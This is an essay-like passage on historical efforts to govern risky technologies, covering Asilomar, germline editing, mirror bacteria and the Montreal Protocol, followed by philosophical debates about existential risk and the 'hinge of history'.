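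Commercial interests had little influence on the pause in recombinant DNA research. A few companies followed the discussions, but nobody was yet selling a product made with the technique, so most researchers who waited lost time and perhaps priority over a rival. The AI companies that paused some of their work in 2026, by contrast, had customers and investors to consider. Berg told Grace that publicly funded scientists should reach an understanding with the public before commercial interests arrive.

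### The criticisms

Most of the scientists who assessed the risks at Asilomar wanted to do the experiments. Pollack later admitted that he would probably have explained away his own worries if they had threatened his work. The organisers had planned to issue their statement without a vote. Participants insisted on one and approved the text overwhelmingly, but the organisers kept editing it afterwards. Some of the strongest critics stayed away and sent an open letter accusing molecular biologists of making a decision that belonged to the public.

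Berg replied that scientists earned trust by raising the alarm about their own work in front of reporters who could describe every quarrel. The historian of science J. Benjamin Hurlbut disagrees, arguing in *Taking responsibility* (Hurlbut, 2025) that this kind of self-government wins the public's acquiescence for a while but eventually breeds distrust. Fredrickson's hearing in 1976 is a better answer to the critics than the presence of journalists, because outsiders could at least argue for changes. By then, though, the choice was mostly about how to do the research safely rather than whether to do it. Berg himself had doubts during the political fight. According to the magazine Distillations, when a television interviewer asked him in 1977 whether he had been right to speak out, he said he did not know what he would do if he had to decide again.

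The organisers also kept biological weapons off the agenda, on the grounds that the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention already banned them. This was a poor reason, because the convention had no inspectors and Soviet officials were planning secret weapons work with recombinant DNA while three Soviet scientists attended the meeting, according to the South Seattle Emerald's *Scientists Came Together to Set Biosafety Standards at Asilomar* (2025). The NIH committee relied on the same treaty in 1982 when it declined to add a ban on weapons research to its guidelines. Still, laboratory safety rules would not have stopped a secret state programme, and a quarrel about weapons could have prevented the agreement the organisers reached.

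They also left out the ethics of altering human beings. Berg and Singer say this was deliberate, because time was short and the applications were speculative. That was reasonable for a short meeting, but it left the subject for later, when agreement might be harder. In 2004 Berg wrote that an Asilomar-style conference on changing human genes would end in acrimony, because money and religious conviction would now divide the participants.

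### CRISPR and the first edited children

In 2012 Jennifer Doudna, Emmanuelle Charpentier and their colleagues turned CRISPR, a defence that bacteria use against viruses, into a tool for editing genes. A researcher makes a short strand of RNA that matches the target gene and guides an enzyme to it. The enzyme cuts the DNA, and the cell changes the gene as it repairs the cut. The method was so cheap and simple that laboratories worldwide took it up within a few years. Used on an early embryo, it can alter the future child's eggs or sperm, so that later generations inherit the change, which biologists call germline editing.

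In March 2015, prominent scientists warned against trying germline editing in people. That December, the American, British and Chinese academies held a summit in Washington. David Baltimore, a signatory of the 1974 letter, chaired the organising committee, and Berg was a member. The committee's statement, which Issues in Science and Technology published as *On Human Gene Editing*, supported laboratory research on embryos but opposed using an edited embryo to start a pregnancy. The committee called clinical use irresponsible until researchers had dealt with the safety problems and society broadly agreed that it was appropriate. But Baltimore said the committee had chosen not to use the words "ban" or "moratorium", according to Xconomy's *Gene Edit Summit Leaders Stop Shy Of Call To Ban Germline Changes*.

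In November 2018 He Jiankui, a biophysicist at the Southern University of Science and Technology in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls from embryos he had edited. He had tried to disable a gene that HIV usually needs to enter cells. The girls' father had HIV, but fertility clinics could already safely prevent a father from passing the virus to his children, so editing exposed the twins to risks for little medical benefit. A third edited child was born to another couple in 2019.

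Since 2003, China's health ministry had forbidden fertility clinics to alter the genes of embryos for reproduction, and many other countries had similar bans. But the Chinese rule was administrative, carried weak penalties, and relied on hospitals and ethics committees to notice violations. Chinese investigators found that He Jiankui had forged an ethical review and raised his own money to avoid supervision. Several American scientists knew of his plans, and some advised him against them, but none alerted the public. He could also claim, with some justification, that the norm was changing, because a 2017 report by the American academies had said that clinical trials might one day be acceptable under strict conditions.

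Almost none of the circumstances that helped in 1974 applied to him. No funder could stop the project by cutting off a grant, thousands of laboratories had the tools, and he apparently expected his colleagues' disapproval to give way to fame. A professional norm can work well on people who need the profession's approval for their next experiment, but it is much weaker against someone who thinks a single success will make his name.

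On 30 December 2019 a Shenzhen court sentenced He Jiankui to three years in prison and fined him 3 million yuan, about $430,000, Xinhua reported in *He Jiankui jailed for illegal human embryo gene-editing* (2019). Two collaborators received shorter terms. Zhang (2019), in *Man sentenced for illegal medical practice*, reports that the crime was practising medicine illegally, since none of the three was a licensed doctor. It is therefore unclear what prosecutors would have done if He Jiankui had held a medical licence.

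China addressed that weakness by amending its criminal law. Since March 2021, implanting an edited human embryo has been a crime, punishable by up to seven years in prison in the worst cases. The amendment took effect six years after the warnings of 2015 and more than two years after the twins were born, too late to protect the three children. There is still time to prevent the larger danger, that inherited changes spread through the population before anyone understands them, and no attempt to copy the experiment has been confirmed.

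Outside China the response has mostly been advice. In 2019 Berg joined scientists from seven countries in calling for a global moratorium on germline editing in the clinic, this time using the word "moratorium". The World Health Organization published recommendations for governments in 2021, and a third summit, held in London in 2023, concluded that clinical germline editing remained unacceptable for the time being. Commercial interest was largely absent at Asilomar, but in 2025 American start-ups announced plans to develop embryo editing. That year, professional societies for gene and cell therapy called for a ten-year moratorium.

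### A warning about mirror bacteria

In December 2024, 38 scientists published a warning in Science about mirror bacteria, which nobody can yet make. Many biological molecules come in two forms that mirror each other, like left and right hands. All known organisms build their proteins from left-handed amino acids and their DNA from right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite form of each.

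Immune systems detect and destroy bacteria partly by the shape of their molecules, so the authors thought a mirror bacterium might evade many of these defences in people, animals and plants. Viruses that infect ordinary bacteria could not infect it, and many of the microbes that eat bacteria might not digest it. If it could live on nutrients that have no handedness, it might spread through soil and water with little to check it. The authors thought building one would take at least a decade and a great deal of money. They asked researchers not to try, and funders not to pay for it, unless strong new evidence showed it would be safe. They supported continued work on single mirror molecules, which may make longer-lasting drugs.

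Like Berg, some of the people raising the alarm had a stake in the research. Kate Adamala, a synthetic biologist at the University of Minnesota and a co-author of the warning, had been working towards a mirror cell and gave it up. Scientists discussed the problem at the fiftieth-anniversary meeting at Asilomar in February 2025, whose programme also included biological weapons, according to the Los Angeles Review of Books' *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will*. Conferences followed in Paris that June and in Manchester in September. Charitable foundations paid for much of the work. A UNESCO bioethics committee recommended a precautionary global moratorium.

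The participants mostly agree that nobody should build a mirror bacterium, but disagree about how far research should go before that point. One proposal is to stop before building a mirror ribosome, the machine that assembles proteins, because it would remove one of the largest obstacles to a living mirror cell. Opponents reply that the same machine could make useful drugs cheaply. The choice resembles Collingridge's dilemma, except that an experiment to find out how dangerous the organism is could itself cause the disaster.

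None of these recommendations binds a laboratory. The scientists have more time than Berg's committee had, because laboratories had already scheduled the experiments that worried him. For now, a few funders could also block the work by refusing to support it, since it requires rare skills and long, expensive projects. Both advantages will shrink as the methods for making mirror molecules improve.

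## The ozone layer and the Montreal Protocol

Institutions have rarely caught up with a technology as well as they did with the chemicals that destroy ozone. Ozone is a form of oxygen found mostly in the stratosphere, about 15 to 30 kilometres above the ground, where it absorbs ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer and cataracts and damages crops. By the early 1970s, industry was making roughly 800,000 tonnes of these chemicals a year, and nobody had noticed that they destroyed ozone.

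### How the chemicals destroy ozone

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are compounds of chlorine, fluorine and carbon. American chemists developed them around 1930 to replace refrigerants that could poison people or catch fire. CFCs do neither and react with almost nothing, so manufacturers also used them to propel sprays, form the bubbles in plastic foam and clean circuit boards.

This stability causes the damage. Rain does not wash CFCs out of the air and nothing near the ground breaks them down, so over several years they drift up into the stratosphere. There, strong ultraviolet light splits off a chlorine atom, which sets off two reactions:

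Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The chlorine takes an oxygen atom from an ozone molecule and leaves ordinary oxygen behind. It then loses that atom to a free oxygen atom and can react with more ozone. One chlorine atom can destroy thousands of ozone molecules before it ends up in a less reactive compound. Bromine from halons, a related group of chemicals used in fire extinguishers, is more destructive than chlorine.

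The loss is worst over Antarctica. The treaty's Ozone Secretariat explains that a ring of winds called the polar vortex traps very cold air there each winter and spring, and clouds form in that air. Reactions on the cloud particles turn the chlorine back into forms that sunlight can split. When the sun returns in spring, much of the ozone disappears within weeks.

### From a calculation to a treaty

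Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, chemists at the University of California, Irvine, warned in *Nature* in June 1974 that chlorine from CFCs could destroy ozone. They had no measurements of ozone loss. They knew that CFCs were building up in the air, could find nothing in the lower atmosphere that removed them, and worked out how the chlorine would react higher up. Manufacturers called this speculation, though DuPont, the largest, promised to stop making CFCs if reputable evidence showed a danger to health.

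American shoppers started buying fewer spray cans before any law restricted them. The US government then banned the manufacture of CFCs for nearly all aerosols from October 1978, and Canada, Sweden and Norway took similar steps. Progress then stalled. Other uses of CFCs kept growing, and revised models in the early 1980s predicted less damage than earlier ones had. The Vienna Convention of March 1985 committed governments to cooperate on research but did not require any cuts.

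Two months later, Joe Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey reported that spring ozone over their station at Halley Bay had fallen by about a third since the early 1970s. No model had predicted this. An American satellite had recorded the same low values, but the software had flagged them as possible errors. Governments adopted the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987, and it took effect on 1 January 1989.

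### How the treaty works

The original protocol required industrial countries to freeze their consumption of the five main CFCs at the 1986 level in 1989, then cut it to 80 percent of that level from 1993 and 50 percent from 1998. Developing countries with low consumption could wait ten years longer. These cuts could not have solved the problem, because CFCs last for 50 to 100 years in the air. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) estimated that emissions had to fall by about 85 percent just to stop the concentration rising.

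The Montreal Protocol's drafters expected to tighten its terms. The treaty requires governments to reassess the controls at least every four years, with advice from expert panels. According to the International Institute for Sustainable Development (IISD), three panels cover the science, the environmental effects, and technology and economics. Many members of the technology panel have worked in the industries concerned, so they can tell governments which uses have a practical substitute. Because the treaty fixes the timetable, nobody has to win a political argument before a review can begin.

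After a review, governments can make deeper or earlier cuts in a chemical already on the list by adopting an "adjustment", which takes a two-thirds majority if they cannot reach consensus. An adjustment binds every member about six months after formal notice. It needs no new ratification, which removes most of the veto points that slow a treaty. In London in 1990, governments replaced the planned halving of CFCs with a complete phase-out by 2000. Two years later, in Copenhagen, they brought the deadline for industrial countries forward to 1996. Some proposals for regulating AI borrow the idea of adjustments.

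Adding a new chemical to the protocol requires an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it. The Kigali Amendment of 2016 covers hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which replaced CFCs in many refrigerators and air conditioners. HFCs do not harm ozone but are powerful greenhouse gases. In July 2026, the Ozone Secretariat was still appealing to 25 members to ratify it. Even so, worldwide production and consumption of HFCs peaked in 2023, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026).

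The protocol's trade rules discouraged countries from staying out of the treaty. Members had to stop importing CFCs from non-members, then stop exporting CFCs to them, and also refuse their products that contained CFCs, such as refrigerators. A country outside the treaty would lose suppliers and customers in member countries, and a manufacturer could not escape the controls by moving its factory to a non-member country.

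China and India still declined to join the treaty, because they wanted cheap refrigeration and had done little to cause the problem. In 1990 the industrial countries agreed to a Multilateral Fund that pays the extra cost of switching to other chemicals. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. Every country has now ratified the treaty.

The fund is under strain. KT Press' *Kigali Climate Protocol Faces $1.7 Billion Funding Challenge and Unexplained Industrial Emissions* (2026) reports that it received a record $965 million for 2024–2026. The technology panel estimated that the fund would need between $1.23 billion and $1.69 billion for the next three years, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026). In November 2026 governments agreed on $695 million, almost half of it unspent money carried over. This is little more than half the panel's lower estimate, though the Ozone Secretariat called it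 adequate.

### The results so far

Countries have phased out 99.5 percent of ozone-depleting substances, according to the Ozone Secretariat. The World Meteorological Organization's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* reports that levels of these substances in the Antarctic stratosphere have fallen by about a third since their peak around 2000, relative to the level before the ozone hole appeared. It also cites the 2022 scientific assessment, which projected that if current policies continue, ozone will return to its 1980 values by about 2066 over Antarctica, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere. The full text of the next assessment is due at the end of 2026, according to the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration's web page *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026).

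The size of the Antarctic hole still varies greatly with the weather. In 2025 it was unusually small, but in 2026 it was the seventh largest since satellite monitoring began in 1979, because the polar vortex was exceptionally strong. The Pulse of NH's *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade* (2026) quotes the NASA scientist Paul Newman's estimate that the 2026 hole would have been 1 to 2 million square miles larger with the chlorine and bromine levels of 2000. The report puts the expected recovery in the 2070s, somewhat later than the 2022 assessment did.

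The treaty has also slowed global warming, since CFCs trap heat. IISD cites an estimate that the original controls will prevent up to 1°C of warming by 2050, though this was not the negotiators' main aim in 1987.

The Montreal Protocol exempts ozone-depleting chemicals used as feedstock, the raw material for other products, because governments expected this use to decline and only about 0.5 percent to leak. A study in *Nature Communications* found that feedstock use rose by 163 percent between 2000 and 2024 and that about 3.6 percent escapes, according to Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026). At current rates, these leaks could delay the ozone layer's recovery outside the polar regions by about seven years. Governments discussed the problem in November 2025 but postponed a decision, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 3–7 November 2025* (2025).

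### The missing CFC-11

The worst known violation involved CFC-11, which manufacturers had used to make insulating foam. Governments had reported almost no production since 2010, when the ban reached developing countries, so the concentration in the air should have fallen steadily. In May 2018 Stephen Montzka of NOAA and his colleagues reported in *Nature* that the decline had slowed by about half after 2012. Old foam and refrigerators leak CFC-11, but not enough to explain the change, so somebody had to be making about 13,000 tonnes a year more than before. The difference in concentration between the northern and southern hemispheres had also grown, which meant the source was in the north, and other gases in the samples pointed to eastern Asia.

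Two months later, the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, published interviews with Chinese foam makers who admitted using CFC-11 because it was cheaper and worked better than the legal alternatives. In 2019 Matthew Rigby, Sunyoung Park and their colleagues combined measurements from stations in South Korea and Japan with models of the wind, and traced at least 40 to 60 percent of the global increase to eastern China, mainly Shandong and Hebei provinces. The Chinese government inspected foam factories, destroyed illegal production equipment and prosecuted some offenders. Global emissions had fallen back to about their earlier level by 2019, soon enough to avoid a long delay in the ozone layer's recovery.

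It took about six years to discover the CFC-11 violation and less than two to correct most of it. Luck helped, because the offenders were upwind of two good monitoring stations. Large parts of the world have no station nearby, and at a meeting in November 2026 governments failed to agree on arrangements for new ones. Measurements also show more HFC-23, a potent greenhouse gas produced as a by-product of making a common refrigerant, than governments' reports can explain. At the same meeting, governments asked for more analysis and encouraged countries to share their data voluntarily, a much weaker response than the one to CFC-11.

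Outsiders can verify compliance with the Montreal Protocol without entering a country's territory, whereas the atomic controls proposed in 1946 would have required inspectors to enter. Scientists in one country can detect a hidden CFC factory in another, and a government reveals no military secrets by closing it.

### Why it worked

People usually attribute the Montreal Protocol's success to the small number of CFC producers. Roughly two dozen companies made nearly all the world's CFCs, and DuPont alone made about a quarter, so governments could control production without policing millions of refrigerator owners. The illegal production of CFC-11 supports this explanation, since it came from small, concealed plants supplying a scattered industry.

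Existing substitutes explain only part of the Montreal Protocol's success. Spray cans were easy to change because cheaper propellants and simple pumps already existed, so the 1978 bans began with spray cans. But in 1987 nobody was selling a replacement for the CFCs in most refrigerators and car air conditioners. DuPont had identified candidates in the 1970s but largely stopped work on them around 1980, when regulation seemed less likely and there was no market for a more expensive chemical. The treaty created that market, and substitutes went on sale within a few years. Electronics firms found that they could clean many circuit boards with water instead of CFCs, or skip the cleaning. The treaty did not produce substitutes for every use, however. Earth Negotiations Bulletin notes that aircraft still carry halon 1301 to put out fires because no effective alternative exists.

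Regulation also helped change industry's position. The main American trade group accepted the idea of international limits in September 1986, when it faced possible strict American rules that would not bind its European competitors. DuPont did not announce that it would stop making CFCs until March 1988, six months after the treaty was signed and after a scientific panel had found ozone losses over the northern hemisphere too. DuPont's support made the later phase-out much easier, but it came too late to explain the first agreement.

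Visible harm is an even weaker explanation. The United States banned CFC aerosols based on a theory supported by laboratory work and some measurements in the stratosphere. The ozone hole alarmed the public in 1985, but scientists had not settled its cause when governments met in Montreal in September 1987. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, wrote in *Ozone Diplomacy* (1991) that the hole had not driven the negotiations because its cause was still unknown. Research aircraft were flying into it from Chile that month, and NASA announced the first strong evidence that chlorine was responsible two weeks after the signing. The discovery of the hole probably contributed more to the 1990 agreement to phase out CFCs than to the original treaty.

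Another reason, often left out, is that the richest countries stood to gain even if they acted alone. The EPA estimated that cutting CFCs would cost the United States about $21 billion, and that the benefits, mostly from preventing skin cancer deaths, would exceed a trillion dollars even if no other country joined. Such estimates depend heavily on how one values lives far in the future, but the benefits would exceed the costs even if the estimates were far off. Unlike governments negotiating over nuclear weapons, which thought disarming first would endanger them, the American government saw no such danger in cutting CFCs first.

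Finally, the damage built up slowly. Each year of delay added more chlorine, but no single year was decisive, so governments could begin with inadequate cuts and correct them later. A fast-moving technology made by many producers, rather than a few, lacks this margin for error. It may also lack a substitute if its dangerous abilities are the same ones that customers want. Visible harm could still occur and its makers could still change their minds, but both might happen too late to help.

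### Response time and window

Oregon's ban on CFC spray cans took effect in 1977, about three years after Molina and Rowland's paper warned of the danger. The federal ban took effect a little over four years after the paper, and the first binding international limits took fourteen and a half years. An effective response took almost seventeen years, until March 1991, when the phase-out agreed in London began to bind governments.

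The Montreal Protocol came too late to prevent the Antarctic ozone hole, which began to form around 1980. To prevent it, governments would have had to phase out CFCs worldwide within about six years of the 1974 theoretical paper that first linked them to ozone loss. The damage will take until the second half of this century to repair.

The response came in time to prevent a far greater loss. In 2009 Newman and his colleagues simulated a world in which production of these chemicals had kept growing by 3 percent a year. In the simulation, about 17 percent of the world's ozone was gone by 2020 and two-thirds by 2065. On that estimate, the world had several decades to prevent severe global damage, and the response took seventeen years.

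Early, partial measures helped to limit CFC production before the Montreal Protocol. Output of the two most common CFCs had been growing by about 10 percent a year before 1974. At that rate, it would have quadrupled by the time the protocol took effect. Instead, output in 1987 was about the same as in 1974, largely because Americans had stopped using CFCs in spray cans.

The time available to respond also depended partly on chance. Paul Crutzen, who shared the 1995 Nobel Prize in Chemistry with Molina and Rowland, pointed out in his Nobel lecture that industry might have developed similar compounds based on bromine, which destroys ozone far more efficiently than chlorine. He thought this would have caused a catastrophic ozone hole everywhere and in every season during the 1970s, probably before chemists knew enough to identify the cause.

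## The argument that humanity is at an unusually dangerous moment

If industry had happened to use bromine where it used chlorine, people might have lost much of the ozone layer before they knew why. Some scientists and philosophers think new technologies now expose humanity to risks of this size so often that the present is the most dangerous period in its history. Most of them also believe the danger will fall sharply if people survive the next few centuries. Much of the argument depends on this second belief, which gets less attention.

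### Sagan, Parfit and Ord

The astronomer Carl Sagan came to the problem while thinking about life on other planets. One possible reason why nobody has heard from other civilisations is that they destroy themselves soon after they learn how. In 1978 Sagan called despair over this possibility "quite premature" (quoted in Nielsen 2023). He named the dangerous period "technological adolescence", a phrase that Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, has since applied to AI. In *Pale Blue Dot* (1994) Sagan imagined many planets on which a species discovers the laws of nature and suddenly gains the power to save or take lives on a vast scale. Some species set limits on what anyone may do and survive this "time of perils", while others die out. Like Bertrand Russell, Sagan blamed a shortage of wisdom, but his metaphor is more hopeful than Russell's view because adolescence ends.

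The philosopher Derek Parfit wrote in 1984 that the next few centuries would be the most important in human history, and in 2011 that "we live during the hinge of history". He expected people to gain the power to transform themselves and their successors. If they acted wisely for a few centuries, their descendants could spread through the galaxy. In a 2015 talk he added that Earth may have the only intelligent beings in the observable universe, in which case nobody could replace them. MacAskill (2020) points out in *Are we living at the hinge of history?* that Parfit's books assert the claim without arguing for it.

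In *The Precipice* (2020), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord dates the dangerous period from the first atomic test in July 1945, because before then only nature was at all likely to end humanity. He argues that natural risks must be small, since our species has survived for about 2,000 centuries. If the risk had been 1 percent a century, the chance of lasting that long would have been about two in a billion. Other mammal species also typically last for hundreds of thousands of years, which is useful evidence because we could only ever have observed our own species surviving. We have no comparable record for weapons and engineered diseases, because people have had the power to destroy themselves for only about eighty years.

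Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at one in six, meaning human extinction, or a collapse or tyranny from which humanity could never recover. He gave one in ten for AI with goals that conflict with ours, one in thirty for engineered pandemics, one in a thousand each for nuclear war and climate change, and one in ten thousand for all natural causes together. These are personal judgements, and Ord warns that each could easily be three times too high or too low. If the same margin applies to the total, it could be anywhere from one in eighteen to one in two. Most of the total comes from AI and engineered pandemics, which have never caused a catastrophe of this kind, so there are no past cases from which to estimate the risk.

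Others have made similar guesses. Participants at a 2008 Oxford conference gave a median estimate of 19 percent for human extinction by 2100, according to *High risk, low reward* (2023) by David Thorstad, a philosopher who doubts the usual conclusions from such figures. The astronomer Martin Rees put the chance of civilisation collapsing, a less extreme outcome, at 50 percent. This rough agreement only weakly supports Ord's estimate, because people who attend a conference on global catastrophes are more likely than most to expect one.

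### Bostrom's urn

Nick Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis, published in 2019, places less emphasis on wisdom and more on institutions. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial) or some shade of grey. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it, and no ball can be put back. According to *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world*, an essay critical of his conclusions, Bostrom counts a civilisation as devastated if at least 15 percent of the world's people die or global output falls by more than half for over a decade. Fifteen percent is about 1.2 billion people, so many disasters that meet Bostrom's definition would fall well short of Ord's.

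Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis, quoted in the forum post *The vulnerable world hypothesis by Bostrom*, is that if technological development continues, some set of capabilities will eventually make devastation extremely likely, unless civilisation "sufficiently exits the semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, governments cannot reliably stop individuals or small groups from doing what almost everyone condemns, and no authority can reliably make governments cooperate. People's motives also vary so widely that a few would destroy civilisation even if they died too. If one person in a million felt that way, there would be about 8,000 such people.

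Bostrom describes four types of vulnerability:

| Type | What goes wrong | Bostrom's illustration |
|---|---|---|
| Type-1, "easy nukes" | A few people can cheaply cause mass destruction | A nuclear bomb that anyone could make from household materials |
| Type-2a, "safe first strike" | Powerful states gain by attacking first | Arsenals that an enemy could destroy without suffering retaliation |
| Type-2b, "worse global warming" | Very many people each gain from doing a little harm | A climate several times more sensitive to carbon dioxide |
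| Type-0, "surprising strangelets" | Researchers cause a disaster they did not foresee | A physics experiment that creates particles able to convert ordinary matter |

The imagined case of bromine refrigerants combines two of these, because nobody would have known of the danger and everyone would have had a reason to buy a refrigerator. Bostrom also gives a real, milder example of an unforeseen result. When the United States tested a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in 1954, the yield was fifteen megatons instead of the expected six, because the designers had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would not add to the explosion.

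Bostrom considers a complete halt to technological progress neither realistic nor desirable, and doubts that anyone could remove every destructive person's motives. He thinks only much stronger preventive policing and global governance would protect against black balls in general. Policing would deal mainly with easy nukes, and global governance with arms races. To show how far policing might have to go, he imagines everyone wearing a "freedom tag", a collar with cameras and microphones. Software would scan the recordings, and officers would review anything suspicious. He presents this as a thought experiment about what a dangerous enough technology might require, and leaves open whether his hypothesis is true.

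Small risks add up over repeated draws from the urn. If each draw has a 1 percent chance of ruin, the chance of surviving n draws is 0.99ⁿ, which is 37 percent after 100 draws and 5 percent after 300. A civilisation could therefore be right to expect its next invention to be safe, even though it is unlikely to survive if it keeps inventing in the same way.

But these figures assume that the draws are independent and equally risky, which isn't true of inventions. Researchers choose what to work on, and they often learn from one discovery what to expect from the next. They can sometimes recognise that an invention would be dangerous before anyone has made it, as biologists did with mirror bacteria. Inventions also tend to do damage gradually. CFCs had been on sale for about forty years when Molina and Rowland published their warning, and governments still had time to prevent the worst of the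 damage.

The urn also contains defences, such as vaccines, better sensors and substitutes for harmful chemicals, which can make later inventions safer. Suppose the first draw carries a 1 percent risk and each draw reduces the risk of the next by a fiftieth. The chance of surviving 100 draws is then 65 percent, and it stays above 60 percent however many draws follow. If each draw instead increases the risk of the next by a fiftieth, the chance of surviving 100 draws is only 4 percent. The result depends mostly on whether protection improves faster than destructive power, which we can't tell from the metaphor. Bostrom accepts that the order matters, and recommends developing protective technologies before dangerous ones.

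The most serious objection to Bostrom's remedy, which he acknowledges, is that it could bring tyranny. A world government that could watch everyone would be extremely hard to remove, and Ord would count a permanent tyranny as an existential catastrophe. The risk would also accumulate, as it does with repeated draws from the urn, because the surveillance would have to continue for as long as the black ball was available. If the chance of a tyrant taking over such a system were only half a percent a year, it would reach 39 percent over a century. Intrusive policing might also radicalise some people into wanting to destroy civilisation.

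Bostrom's remedy would also be hard to put into practice. In 1946 governments could not agree on international control of a single industry, although they knew what the bomb could do. His remedy would require far more trust between them, and they would have to build that trust before the first disaster in order to prevent it. The hypothesis could still be true even if there is no acceptable remedy.

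### MacAskill's case against the hinge of history

William MacAskill, another Oxford philosopher, agrees that the present is unusual but doubts that it is the most influential time. He measures a time's influence by how much good a person can expect to do by spending a given amount of money or effort then rather than investing it. At a real return of 5 percent a year, money grows about 17,000-fold in 200 years, so people who care about the distant future should save for their successors unless present opportunities are exceptionally good.

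MacAskill's first argument is about probability. If humanity settles even a small part of the galaxy, a trillion trillion people could still be born. With no other information, the chance that someone alive today is among the million most influential of them is one in a million trillion, roughly the chance of being dealt three royal flushes in a row. With only a hundred trillion people to come, it is still one in 100 million. Raising the second figure to one in ten would require evidence about 10 million times more likely if the claim were true than if it were false. MacAskill estimates that this factor is about three for a clinical trial that just reaches statistical significance, and thinks that informal arguments about the future of technology deserve little more weight.

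Any order of a shuffled pack of cards is very improbable, but if the cards come out in perfect order, the most likely explanation is that nobody shuffled them. By the same reasoning, MacAskill thinks that people who find themselves at the centre of history have more reason to suspect their own thinking. He quotes Li Si, an adviser to the king of Qin in the third century BC, who called the chance to unify China "the one moment in 10,000 ages". Qin did unify China, but its dynasty fell about fifteen years later.

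MacAskill's second argument is that people in later periods know more. A well-educated European in 1600 believed that witches could raise storms and that mice formed spontaneously in straw, and had no idea that an asteroid could wipe out humanity. Money spent on that person's charitable priorities would probably have done less good than the same money spent today. Even in 1970 nobody had developed the theory of nuclear winter. If knowledge and moral understanding keep improving, people born in later centuries should be able to use resources better than anyone alive now.

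MacAskill concedes that some facts support Parfit's view. Humanity still lives on one planet, where a single disaster could reach everyone, and technology is advancing at a rate that cannot last. By his calculation, growth of 2 percent a year for 10,000 years would produce 10¹⁹ times today's world output for every atom in the galaxy. Dangerous inventions are more likely to come when progress is fast than when it is slow. He thinks this makes it plausible that the most influential people will live within the next few thousand years, but not likely that they are alive now.

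In *The hinge of history hypothesis* (2022), Andreas Mogensen, then a colleague of MacAskill's, objected that this first argument addresses a different claim from Parfit's. He argued that MacAskill's version assumes humanity will survive and become enormously numerous. Anyone who knew that version to be true would have no reason to worry about extinction this century, whereas Parfit thought the present mattered because survival was uncertain.

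The probability also changes once extinction is possible. MacAskill divides by the number of future people, but if that number is uncertain, the right figure is the average of 1/N, where N is the number of people in millions, not 1 divided by the average of N. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that the 7.7 billion people alive when Mogensen wrote are the last. That possibility alone contributes 0.1 × 1/7,700, or about one in 77,000, which is about 13 orders of magnitude larger than one in a million trillion. The probability is still small, but ordinary evidence could raise it considerably.

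Ord suggested a different starting probability that gives more weight to people who live early. MacAskill replied that it would depend too heavily on which group one counted and would have led people to expect that the most influential humans lived long ago.

Mogensen also finds the distinction between spending and investing unclear. MacAskill counts recruiting more altruists as investment, but seems to count a lasting change in society's values as spending. Even if people can do more good by spending now than they could in 1600, the same may be true of investing. A donor needs to know how much more good one does than the other, which can't be determined from a rise in the value of spending alone.

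Mogensen's reply seriously weakens the argument from probability. The argument from knowledge is stronger, but it is mainly advice for philanthropists, since governments cannot postpone nuclear safeguards for two centuries while the money earns interest. The argument also does not show that current risks are low, because a century can be very dangerous even if a later one is more influential.

### What the future is worth if the danger lasts

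People who worry about extinction often say that preventing it has astronomical value because so many future lives are at stake. Thorstad (2022) objects to this claim in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, using a model developed by Ord and Thomas Adamczewski to show that a high risk of extinction makes the claim harder to defend.

Let each century that humanity survives be worth v, and let the chance of extinction be r in every century. Humanity survives the first century with probability 1 − r, the first two with probability (1 − r)², and so on. The expected value of the future is therefore

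V = v[(1 − r) + (1 − r)² + (1 − r)³ + …] = v(1 − r)/r.

If r is 20 percent, the whole future is worth only four times as much as one century, compared with 999 times as much if r is 0.1 percent.

Now suppose someone removes a fraction f of this century's risk and leaves later risks unchanged. The chance of surviving the century rises by fr. Surviving is worth v for this century plus v(1 − r)/r for the expected future after it, a total of v/r. The gain is therefore fr × v/r = fv. The risk r cancels out because a higher risk means more danger to remove but a shorter expected future to save. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth a tenth of a century, whether the risk was 20 percent or 2 percent.

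A tenth of a century of human life is a great deal, but not an astronomical amount. Assuming that later centuries will be better than this one does not help the argument much. If value grows in proportion to the number of centuries that have passed, cutting a 20 percent risk by a tenth is worth half of the present century, while cutting a 0.2 percent risk by a tenth is worth fifty of them. In this version of the model, greater pessimism about extinction makes reducing the risk less valuable.

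The result changes if the danger is temporary. Suppose the risk is 20 percent a century for N centuries and then falls to a much lower level for good. Thorstad calculates what it would be worth to cut this century's risk by a tenth, in multiples of v:

| Risk per century afterwards | Danger lasts 2 centuries | 10 centuries | 50 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.1 percent | 16 | 2.8 | 0.1 |
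| 0.01 percent | 160 | 26.9 | 0.1 |

Reducing existential risk has large value only when the dangerous period is short and the risk afterwards is tiny. *High risk, low reward* compares two people who each have a 20 percent chance of dying every day. One is in danger for only a weekend, so it makes sense to spend almost anything to survive it, while the other is in danger for a year and is so unlikely to survive that the money would be better spent on enjoying the time left.

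In a later paper, *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, Thorstad (2023) argued that defenders of astronomical stakes overlook how much safety a long future requires. Thorstad criticises them for adding up risk over vast periods, ignoring the other dangers that remain after one is removed, and neglecting how populations change. For humanity to have even a one-in-a-million chance of lasting a billion years, a constant extinction risk could be no higher than about 1.4 in a million per century.

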